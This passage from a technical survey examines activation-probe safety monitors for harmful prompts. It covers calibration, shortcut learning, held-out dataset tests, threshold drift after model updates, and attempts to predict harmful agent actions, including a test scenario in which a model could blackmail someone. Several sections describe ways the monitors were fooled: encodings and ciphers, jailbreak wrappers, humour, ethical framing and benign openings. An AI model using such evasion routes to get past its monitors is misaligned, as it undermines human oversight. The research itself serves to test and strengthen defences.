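Some developers want the score to be a probability instead of just an input to an alarm. Such a score is calibrated if its values match how often prompts are harmful, so that, for example, 80% of the prompts scored 0.8 are harmful. A score can be calibrated without having a controlled false-positive rate, and vice versa.

#### Measuring and correcting the error

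The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for benign ones. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) sorts the predictions into ten equally wide bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the share of positive cases in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

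Suppose a probe gives 50 prompts a 0.9 probability of being harmful and another 50 a probability of 0.2. In the first group 40 prompts are harmful, and in the second 5 are, so the true shares are 0.8 and 0.1. Both are 0.1 below the probe's probabilities, which makes the ECE 0.1. The table compares this probe with a corrected version and with a useless one that gives every prompt the same probability.

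| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.85 |
| 0.45 for every prompt | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

The useless probe has a perfect ECE because 45% of prompts are harmful. The Brier score shows the difference because it also rewards separating harmful prompts from benign ones. The correction does not improve the alarm. An alarm that flags the high group has a false-positive rate of 10/55, or 18%, both before and after the correction.

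The most common correction is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, on held-out labelled prompts:

p = σ(a × score + b)

Platt scaling converts the probe's output before the sigmoid, s, into a probability using sigmoid(as + b), where a and b are fitted to labeled data. As long as a is positive, the ranking stays the same, so the detection rate at any given false-positive rate doesn't change. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that sets b to zero. Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases, which is more flexible but easier to overfit.

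Published results show that calibration and ranking are separate. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Platt scaling reduced calibration error with almost no change in ranking. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe had a very low ECE of 0.014 but an AUROC of only 0.81. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), linear probes ranked medical statements well but had an average ECE of 0.341, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234. For one language model in that study, the cutoff that gave the largest gap between the detection and false-positive rates varied from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of language.

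#### Why a calibrated probability doesn't fix the false-positive rate

In the two-dimensional example, the probe is perfectly calibrated when half the prompts are harmful. Flagging every prompt with a probability above 0.5 would give a false-positive rate of 13% on the harmless prompts. Reducing that rate to 1% requires a cutoff of about 0.94.

The probabilities are also wrong when harmful prompts are rarer than in the data used to fit them. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a prompt to which the probe assigns a probability of 0.94 has only a 1.5% chance of being harmful. Subtracting ln(999), or 6.91, from the score before applying the sigmoid corrects this. The false-positive rate at a fixed score threshold doesn't change, because it depends only on the scores of benign prompts.

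A developer therefore needs only benign prompts to keep the false-positive rate at a chosen level, but needs both harmful and benign prompts to calibrate probabilities. Calibration also requires knowing how common harm is in real traffic, which is often hard to estimate.

Calibrated probabilities are most useful when the developer can put a cost on each kind of error. Expected cost is lowest when the system flags a prompt if

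p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is a probability of about 0.01. In the example where one prompt in a thousand is harmful, applying this cutoff to the corrected probabilities flags 1.6% of harmless prompts and 54% of harmful ones. Without the correction, the same cutoff would flag 83% of harmless prompts.

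Like a threshold, a calibration map may not hold for new kinds of prompts. Luo and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to their internal harmfulness score and kept the fitted map fixed. This reduced the ECE from 0.045 to 0.009 on familiar prompts, but the ECE was between 0.146 and 0.399 on several kinds of unfamiliar ones.

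## Testing the score on prompts unlike its training data

A probe can separate harmful prompts from benign ones almost perfectly without detecting harm if the two groups also differ in some other way, such as length, format or a few characteristic words. Researchers call such a difference a shortcut. Test prompts drawn from the same datasets as the training prompts usually contain the same shortcut, so a high AUROC on them doesn't show whether the probe detects harm or the shortcut.

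Suppose the harmful training prompts are all questions and the benign ones are all instructions. A probe could then learn to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, or questions from instructions.

| Prompt | In the training data? | Does "flag harmful requests" flag it? | Does "flag questions" flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I break into a parked car? | yes | yes | yes |
| Write a thank-you note to my aunt | yes | no | no |
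| Write a letter to blackmail my boss | no | yes | no |
| How do magnets work? | no | no | yes |

Both rules classify every training prompt correctly, and adding more prompts of the first two kinds would not change that. A trained probe will resemble the rule whose property separates the hidden states more cleanly. The last two kinds of prompt distinguish the rules, because the second rule misclassifies all of them.

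### Probes that failed on unfamiliar datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found failures of this kind in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Their probes read the last token's activations at the last layer. Each probe was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was always above 98%.

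For a harder test, they trained the score on benign prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested it on three other datasets. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Dolly (benign) flagged | HarmBench (harmful) flagged | AdvBench (harmful) flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 12.4–20.8% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
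| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 4.8–11.0% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

When trained on ForbiddenQuestions, the probes on six of the seven models flagged a larger share of Dolly's benign prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. In the Gemma and Llama families, the probe on the larger model always detected fewer harmful prompts.

The form of the prompts may explain much of this. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca consists mainly of instructions. AdvBench requests, such as "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally", are also instructions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would miss them.

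These results use a single threshold, so they don't show how well the scores rank prompts. On Llama-3.1 70B, one probe flagged 5.4% of Dolly prompts and 0.4% of AdvBench prompts. Those rates are consistent with an AUROC anywhere from nearly 0 to about 0.95. The AUROC would be about 0.95 if almost all the AdvBench prompts scored just below the threshold but above the rest of Dolly. In that case, lowering the threshold would fix the alarm. If the probe instead ranked Dolly prompts above AdvBench prompts, it would need new training data.

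Other design choices made little difference. On the three models that Wang and colleagues compared, probes detected 32% to 46% of AdvBench prompts from the middle layer and 34% to 43% from the last layer. Probes on base models, which have had no chat or safety training, failed about as badly as probes on chat models.

#### Word counts and cleaned prompts

The same researchers trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each word or short phrase without using a language model. Their accuracy on familiar datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%, so counting words is enough to do well on these benchmarks. This doesn't prove that the probes use the same words, and the comparison covers only familiar datasets, where neither method was likely to fail.

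A second experiment tests more directly whether the probes detect harm or wording. GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of each prompt but kept its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these prompts as benign. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of them, depending on the model and the datasets.

GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their harmless meaning. The share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%, so a prompt's phrasing strongly affected its classification.

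Two features of this experiment make the size of the effect uncertain. First, the reported percentages are too finely spaced for a 20% test split, so the cleaned sets seem to include rewrites of prompts that the probes were trained on. A probe may flag a near-copy of a harmful training prompt even if it detects harm reasonably well elsewhere. Second, the researchers reworded only the cleaned prompts. If the probes would also have classified reworded harmful prompts as benign, the rewording made everything look benign.

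Trigger words also caused errors. On the safe questions in XSTest, the probes had false-positive rates of 40% to 80%, compared with the 23% to 36% that Doda found. The evidence is strong that these probes relied on format and vocabulary, but it doesn't show that every probe must, since each of these was trained on only one harmful and one benign dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each.

### Five controls for shortcuts

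#### Hold out a whole dataset

The first control is to train on all datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for every dataset. Fomin (2026) did this in the ICLR workshop paper *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and merging two of the datasets for the test. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in an email or other data the model processes. Fomin compared the results with those from ordinary cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of every dataset and tests on the remaining fifth.

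| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The second column pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, so some of the drop may come from differences in their scales. But Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, which slightly inflates the results.

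The results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections against AI agents, but only 42.8% of the HarmBench requests. On Qwen 3.5 2B, it detected none of the InjecAgent attacks. The false-positive rate on Enron emails was 0.8% when other Enron emails were in the training data and 17.4% when they were not.

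More varied training data probably helps. Fomin's Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench without training on it, while the probes that Wang and colleagues built for the same model detected 41.7% at best. The two studies also differ in their classifiers and token positions, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

Eleven of the datasets in Fomin's test contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. This is easy to do from the final layer's hidden states, which a separate classifier used to identify the dataset correctly 89.1% of the time.

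Fomin tried to remove this source information by taking out the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, but accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The targeted removal raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, which suggests that some directions carry information about both source and harm. Fomin tried seven remedies in all, including several ways of reweighting the training data, and the best gained only 0.7 points.

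#### Apply each transformation to both classes

If only the harmful prompts are transformed, a score can separate them from the harmless ones by detecting the transformation instead of the harm. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with base64 and two simple ciphers, which replace the letters of a text with other characters. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, their attention score had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A statistic that measures how evenly a text uses its characters, and can't detect harm, reached at least 0.997 on the same comparison. The attention score's AUROC therefore isn't evidence that it is robust to encoded attacks.

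Encoding the benign prompts as well lowered the attention score to between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing. Four other models gave similar results. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the model can decode a request well enough to answer it.

The same rule applies to jailbreak wrappers, translation, paraphrasing and added length.

#### Match the wording

Even within one dataset, harmful and benign prompts tend to use different words. A matched test set includes benign prompts with alarming vocabulary, like those in XSTest, and harmful prompts with mild vocabulary. The cleaned prompts provide only the first kind, since all are benign.

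Matching can also improve the training data. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their high-stakes and low-stakes messages in pairs and told it to make the two as similar as possible. In one pair, a resident asks how a town can document illegal dumping by a chemical plant, and an anxious teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. A classifier that used only how often each word appears still labeled 88.9% of the training data correctly, relying on words such as "crisis" and "crucial" for high stakes and "delightful" and "whiskers" for low stakes. A developer should therefore measure how well the words alone predict the label, even when the pairs are carefully written.

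#### Shuffle the labels

The fourth control repeats the whole procedure with randomly reassigned labels. If the AUROC on test prompts stays well above 0.5, test information has leaked into training or the evaluation contains an error. The spread of AUROCs across repeats also shows how much the result can vary by chance.

Luo and colleagues ran this check on their classifier for predicting successful attacks. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.072. The measured AUROC of 0.930 is far above that range, but an AUROC of 0.60 would have been weak evidence with so few successes.

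Shuffling labels only within each dataset can help detect a shortcut, because it preserves the link between dataset and label. A dataset that is entirely harmful keeps all its labels, and a mixed dataset keeps its proportion of harmful prompts. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels still predicts them well, it can do so by identifying which dataset each prompt came from. Shuffling labels across all the datasets can't detect this shortcut, because it breaks the link between dataset and label.

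#### Train a text classifier on the same input

The last control trains a classifier on the text itself instead of the hidden states, with everything else the same, including the training prompts, the split and the tuning effort. McKenzie and colleagues trained a word-frequency classifier on their synthetic messages, and it did much worse than their probe on outside datasets. This comparison is more informative than the naive Bayes one on familiar data, because shortcuts in the training data were less likely to work on the outside datasets.

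Word frequencies are a weak baseline because they ignore most of the context. McKenzie's group also fine-tuned whole language models on the same messages. The probe on Llama-3.3-70B generalised better than a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B but slightly worse than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B. The group suspects it did not tune the Gemma model well enough.

At similar false-positive rates, Fomin's probe detected 59.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 28.9% for Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier. On plain harmful requests, the probe detected 64.7% and Llama Guard 97.4%. These differences don't isolate the value of reading activations, because Llama Guard also learned from other data under a different policy. It also can't receive descriptions of the tools an AI agent uses, so the probe had more text to work with on agent tasks.

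### What activations can add to the text

A model computes its hidden states from the text, so for a fixed model we can write h = f(x), where x is everything the model has received. A probe then computes

score = g(h) = g(f(x))

which is also a function of x. Anyone who has the full text and the model can compute the same score. Information theory expresses the limit as the data-processing inequality:

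I(Y; f(x)) ≤ I(Y; x)

Here Y is the label, and I(Y; x) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about Y. Processing the text can discard information about the label but can't create any. This holds whether the label is harmful intent, refusal, or harmful outcome.

The inequality compares the best possible classifiers, but real classifiers learn from limited data. A text classifier trained from scratch has to learn what words mean, and also how the monitored model behaves if it must predict refusals. The hidden states already encode much of this information in a form that a linear probe may be able to use. A probe can therefore need less compute to run or be easier to train, but its only evidence still comes from the text and the model.

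Existing probes often perform much worse than the model itself does when asked directly. Wang and colleagues asked three of their models whether prompts were harmful. The models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and at least 99.8% of the benign prompts from Alpaca and Dolly. The models therefore had information that the probes didn't capture, although the researchers didn't repeat this test on the cleaned prompts. In McKenzie's study, asking Llama-3.3-70B about the stakes directly also worked better than the best probe on its hidden states. The paper reports a mean AUROC of 0.916 for the probe, but gives the directly prompted model 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.

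Some evidence suggests that activations make learning easier. When Luo and colleagues predicted success on WildJailbreak, activations improved AUROC over word frequencies by an estimated 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.139.

McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. If a monitor sees only part of the text, such as the user's message without the system prompt, the activations may well reveal something missing from that part. A monitor with the full text and unlimited computation could get the same information by running a second copy of the model.

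### Ranking, calibration and thresholds under shift

On new prompts, a score may stop ranking harmful prompts above benign ones, its probabilities may become wrong, or a threshold chosen earlier may stop working. In their second experiment, Luo and colleagues measured these three failures separately for harmful intent. They trained a tree-based classifier on attention measurements from Llama-3.1 8B and applied it to prompts they had altered, making each change to both the harmful and the benign ones.

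In the table, the fixed threshold is a probability of 0.5, and the reset threshold comes from a labelled sample of the new prompts. "Round trip" means English text that was machine-translated into another language and back.

| Test prompts | AUROC | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling on familiar prompts | F1, fixed threshold | F1, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
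| English round trip | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.171 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.065 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.146 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.138 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.123 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

The score's calibration worsens before it loses its ability to rank prompts. On WildJailbreak the AUROC is still 0.850, but the calibration error is eight times as large as on familiar prompts. Platt scaling only partly corrects this, and it makes the calibration error four times as large on the round-trip prompts, which the score already handled well.

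Luo and colleagues also conclude that thresholds fail before rankings, because F1 drops more than AUROC does. The F1 figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. On WildJailbreak, F1 drops from 0.925 to 0.559. Resetting the threshold raises it to only 0.664, and the best possible threshold gives 0.678. Most of the drop must therefore come from the weaker ranking and a different share of harmful prompts, which affects F1 directly. When the researchers gave both classes equal weight, the threshold that worked best on familiar prompts had an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796.

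The problem is clearer with a threshold that the researchers set on 500 benign prompts, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. It flagged 1.2% of familiar benign prompts, and on paraphrases it detected nearly as many harmful prompts as an ideal threshold would. On WildJailbreak it flagged only 0.2% of benign prompts but detected 3% of harmful ones, though a suitable threshold on the same score could have detected 25%. A developer who monitored only the false-positive rate would have seen an apparent improvement and missed the drop in detection.

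Stronger shifts, such as the encodings, destroy the ranking itself, which no calibration map or threshold can restore. Ranking quality on WildJailbreak also varied across models, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.85 on the other four.

The type of classifier also mattered. Logistic regression matched the tree-based classifier on familiar prompts, but on the shifted ones its mean AUROC was only 0.55, compared with 0.75 for the tree-based classifier. Fomin found the opposite pattern with hidden states on Llama-3.1 8B, where logistic regression reached 0.912 on held-out datasets and a small neural network reached 0.841. Neither type is more reliable in general, and you can't tell from results on familiar prompts which one will generalise.

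All the figures in the table come from attention measurements. The same preprint includes two scores adapted from hidden-state methods, one using refusal words and the other a refusal direction. Both had larger threshold gaps on WildJailbreak.

### Probes that generalised

McKenzie and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a probe can work outside its training data. They trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages and tested them on six other datasets: chatbot conversations, requests to use software tools, medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social-media posts about mental health, and prompts from human red-teamers. The mean AUROC was 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.913 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1 8B.

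Two of the six datasets, one of red-teaming prompts and one of mental-health posts, played no part in developing the probes. The probes did better than every text-based monitor except a prompted Llama-3.3-70B on the red-teaming prompts, but worse than almost all of the monitors on the mental-health posts, and the researchers don't know why. The probes were also poorly calibrated on the mental-health posts, and they underestimated the stakes on most datasets.

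Several differences from Wang's study could explain the better results. McKenzie's group trained on varied, paired messages instead of two unrelated datasets. Their best probes combined all the tokens, while Wang's group read only the last token, a method that consistently did poorly in McKenzie's tests. Wang's group also reported accuracy at one threshold, whereas McKenzie's group mainly reported AUROC. At a false-positive rate of 1%, McKenzie's probes had low detection rates on every dataset except the medical reports.

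The test sets were also easier than real traffic. The researchers removed messages that GPT-4o rated ambiguous and balanced the two classes, so the AUROC measures how well a probe separates fairly clear cases.

They also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand and found several ways to make the probe fail. Humour could lower the score, and so could ethical language, as in a request about "responsible money laundering". A harmless opening also lowered the score in a prompt that asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. These cases show how the probe can fail but don't measure how often it does.

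### Other languages, images and video

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic messages in one language at a time (English, French, German or Hindi) and tested them on the others. The change of language had no significant effect on accuracy, and changes in length, tone and style also had little effect. But GPT-4o wrote all the messages, based on the same kinds of situation, so the language test held almost everything else constant.

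Luo and colleagues got worse results on machine-translated prompts, with AUROCs of 0.802 in Chinese and 0.778 in French. In Japanese the AUROC was 0.228, so the score usually ranked benign prompts above harmful ones. They attribute this to the translation software, whose Japanese output was unusually repetitive, and point out that reversing the score would give 0.772. Repetitive text could explain why the classes became harder to separate, but it is less obvious why it would reverse their order. A deployed monitor could not detect that the score should be reversed for Japanese. Wang's experiments were mainly in English and don't show whether the same reversal would occur.

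For images, the main evidence comes from changing a model's behaviour rather than from testing the score as an alarm. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed refusal directions from text prompts in three models that also accept images: Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B. They then amplified the component of each image prompt's activations along the direction. At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so a direction computed from text also carries some information about the safety of images.

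The refusal direction also responds to the presence of an image. In Gemma, both safe and unsafe images projected strongly towards refusal, and amplifying the direction at one layer made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. To correct this, D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for randomly coloured images from the hidden state of each real image. Afterwards, unsafe images lay closer to the refused text prompts and safe images closer to the accepted ones.

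For an alarm, this correction would mainly fix the threshold, because centring shifts all the images' projections equally and leaves their order unchanged. The reported gain in separation was measured with cosine similarity, which centring does affect. In traffic that mixes text and images, the correction could also improve the ranking, because it would shift only the images' projections.

With further adjustments, the method reportedly increased refusals of video jailbreaks on Qwen3-VL by 59.4%. This suggests some transfer from text to video, but a developer would still need detection and false-positive rates to know whether the projection can be used to flag jailbreaks.

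### Predicting an action before it happens

Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods for detecting from an AI agent's activations that it is about to do something harmful. They found that none gave a reliable warning (*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, ICML 2026 workshop paper).

The first method used a direction that separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from the original model with an AUROC of 1.000. The score stayed below its threshold in all 143 contexts taken just before the model's turn, and in all 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe answer that someone else had begun. The direction identified which model was running but did not predict these unsafe continuations.

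In the second method, researchers trained probes on Llama-3.1 8B's activations at the last token of unsafe openings to an answer. These probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained on one subject area and tested on another, the probes did no better than that baseline in five of the six combinations. The AUROC of 0.801 on mixed subjects may therefore come partly from detecting the subject, since some subjects lead to harmful behaviour more often than others.

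The third method used directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Projections onto these directions were meaningful as descriptions of emotion. The researchers then compared two versions of the scenario that begin with the same text. Until the texts diverged, the hidden states were indistinguishable, as the information limit requires. A monitor reading that shared text can estimate how likely blackmail is in general, but it can't tell which version will follow. Adding the emotion directions affected the model's behaviour, but comparisons with directions for cats, weather, sports and geography weakened the evidence that the effect was specific to emotion.

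Fomin and colleagues describe these as negative results of limited scope. The results don't rule out prediction in narrower settings, such as the fixed jailbreak wrappers where Luo and colleagues predicted success well. But they show that a developer who claims to predict actions needs test cases where similar situations lead to different actions. Otherwise, a probe that detects risky situations will appear to predict what the model does in them.

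### Which shifts have had good tests

Researchers have tested probes most thoroughly on English prompts from many unfamiliar public datasets, using models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on familiar data consistently overstates accuracy on these prompts, but the size of the drop varies widely between tests. XSTest is a reasonable check of whether a probe reacts to trigger words in benign prompts, although few studies pair such prompts with harmful ones in equally mild language.

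Studies often test monitors on new attack methods, but they usually use published attacks. Testing on a held-out dataset shows how a monitor handles different prompts, but nobody chose those prompts to defeat it, and Fomin warns against treating this as a test against attackers who adapt. Most of the evidence on very long prompts comes from the Gemini study.

The evidence on languages is limited, consisting largely of machine translations and synthetic messages in a few widely spoken languages. Real users also mix languages, use slang and write in languages the model handles badly. For images and video, there is no comparable measurement of detection at a fixed false-positive rate.

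Researchers have tested changes in real traffic over time the least, although every deployed monitor will face them. The studies above use fixed collections of prompts, many balanced or filtered. A developer can partly address this by regularly labelling a sample of recent traffic, including some prompts the score did not flag, and checking the ranking, calibration and both error rates each time. Without the unflagged prompts, the sample can show false alarms but not harmful requests that the monitor has begun to miss.

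## Carrying a score to an updated or different model

A developer who replaces the monitored model has three options for the safety score. They can apply the old score unchanged, which makes sense only if the new model was built from the old one. They can map the new model's hidden states into a form the old score can use, or they can build a new score by repeating the recipe on the new model. Each option needs its own evidence, because a recipe that works on every model can still produce vectors that work only on the model they came from. Nearly all the evidence below comes from 2026 preprints on open models.

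### Why a vector belongs to one model

A direction has as many numbers as a hidden state of the model it came from. Hidden states have 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1 8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math 7B, so a direction from one model has no dot product with a hidden state from the other.

A harm direction found in one model can fail in another even when their hidden states have the same width. Suppose harm raises the first number in a model's hidden states, so that the harm direction is (1, 0, 0, …). If we swap the first two positions in every weight that reads or writes them, the new model gives exactly the same answers, but the old direction now measures whatever used to be in the second position. Separately trained models differ by much more than a swap, because nothing in training ties a position to a meaning.

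*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Probes for answers to trivia questions did no better than chance when moved from one model to the other. Probes for whether a model's own answer was safe had an average AUROC of 0.639, with large differences between runs.

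An updated model's training starts from the old model's weights, so it keeps much of the old model's internal representation. A direction found in the old model may therefore still work.

### How a threshold fails while the ranking holds

In the two-dimensional example, the trained probe has an AUROC of 0.943, and a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average flags 1% of benign prompts. Suppose an update raises every score by half a standard deviation. The order of the prompts stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But the old threshold is now only 1.83 standard deviations above the benign average, so the false-positive rate becomes

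1 − Φ(2.33 − 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.83) ≈ 3.4%

The table adds two other changes that preserve the ranking.

| Change to the scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.943 | 1.0% | 46% |
| All rise by half a standard deviation | 0.943 | 3.4% | 66% |
| All fall by half a standard deviation | 0.943 | 0.2% | 28% |
| Distances from the benign average grow by 20% | 0.943 | 2.6% | 62% |

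A developer who checks only the AUROC after an update would miss all three.

### Frozen thresholds on 16 public updates

Shire and Kim measured this effect on real updates. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts from hidden states averaged over tokens, and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model. They ran 18 tests covering 16 updates, two of which they tested on two datasets. They counted a threshold as failed if the false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved.

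The first phase covered six updates from a base model to its chat version and one update between two base models. Thresholds failed in 8 of 9 tests, always by flagging more benign prompts. The second phase covered nine updates, eight of them to models that already had chat training. Thresholds failed in 3 of 9 tests, twice by flagging more benign prompts and once by flagging fewer. The table shows seven of the 18 tests.

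| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection rate, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Llama-3 8B to Llama-3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
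| OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat training | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last step of chat training | 1.06 | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The first row shows the worst case, in which the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives 17.4 because it averages the ratio over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 tests. With a threshold that brought false positives back to about 1%, the probe detected only 35.1% of harmful prompts on the updated model, so the higher detection rate in the table doesn't mean the probe improved. The share of XSTest's safe prompts flagged at one middle layer rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

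In the last row, the detection rate halved and false positives almost disappeared. This failure is more dangerous because users would not complain about it. A rule that flags a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 or a final AUROC below 0.70 flagged none of the 18 tests.

The two phases used different mixes of data, and the first gave the models raw text while most of the second used chat templates, so comparing them can't show that chat models are safer to update than base models. The counts also depend on the probe's design. When Shire and Kim read the last template token in the second phase instead of averaging, three tests changed category, though this version also reselected the layer. The researchers chose the cutoff, a factor of two, after seeing the first scores. In four of the 18 tests, the range across random splits included that cutoff, so those classifications are uncertain. No model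 had more than 9 billion parameters, so the study shows that this failure happens but not how often to expect it in a large deployed model.

An anonymous submission described by Shire and Kim provides some independent support. It tested OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B with a 5% target and also found that rankings held while thresholds drifted.

The content of the training seems to matter more than its amount. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After 25 steps on everyday instructions from Alpaca, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it was 21 times the target, and further training did not raise it. They suggest that safety training shifts benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. They did only one training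 run per dataset, but the result is a reason to retest a monitor after an update meant to make the model safer.

### When the ranking fails too

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much larger drops in AUROC. The study tested linear probes on the last prompt token in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The updates included LoRA, quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory) and QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on a quantised model.

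| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits, basic methods | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of the weights only, other methods | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the LoRA matrices into the weights gave almost the same results as adding them at runtime, so the drop came from the weight changes, not from how they were applied.

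How often a probe's performance dropped also depended on its topic. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for private information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for what Duan calls refusal-compliance. Despite its name, the refusal-compliance probe learned to separate XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones, so it measures harmful intent. Its stability is therefore not evidence that a probe for refusal would be stable.

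The 2,520 results are less evidence than they seem, because they come from 84 combinations of model, topic and update, each repeated at six layers with five random seeds. Duan's confidence intervals treat the results as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to remain clear with wider intervals, but it is based on only two models.

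It is unclear why Duan's LoRA updates hurt the ranking so much more than Shire and Kim's updates did. The choice of layer is likely one factor, because Duan included all six layers, whereas Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, they saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. The studies also differ in their datasets, tokens and fine-tuning methods, and Shire and Kim say they can't separate these explanations.

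Duan's results for quantisation concern the ranking and don't show whether a fixed threshold keeps its false-positive rate. Quantisation can also make the ranking worse. In tests by Bakker and Louizos, quantising Qwen2.5 3B to 4 bits lowered the average AUROC of ordinary probes by 0.036, compared with 0.002 for the 7B version.

Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. It ranked the drops in probe performance better than simple averages did, even for kinds of update that were not in its training data. A developer with hundreds of probes could use its predictions to choose which to test first, but Duan does not recommend them as a replacement for testing.

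### Why similar directions are weak evidence

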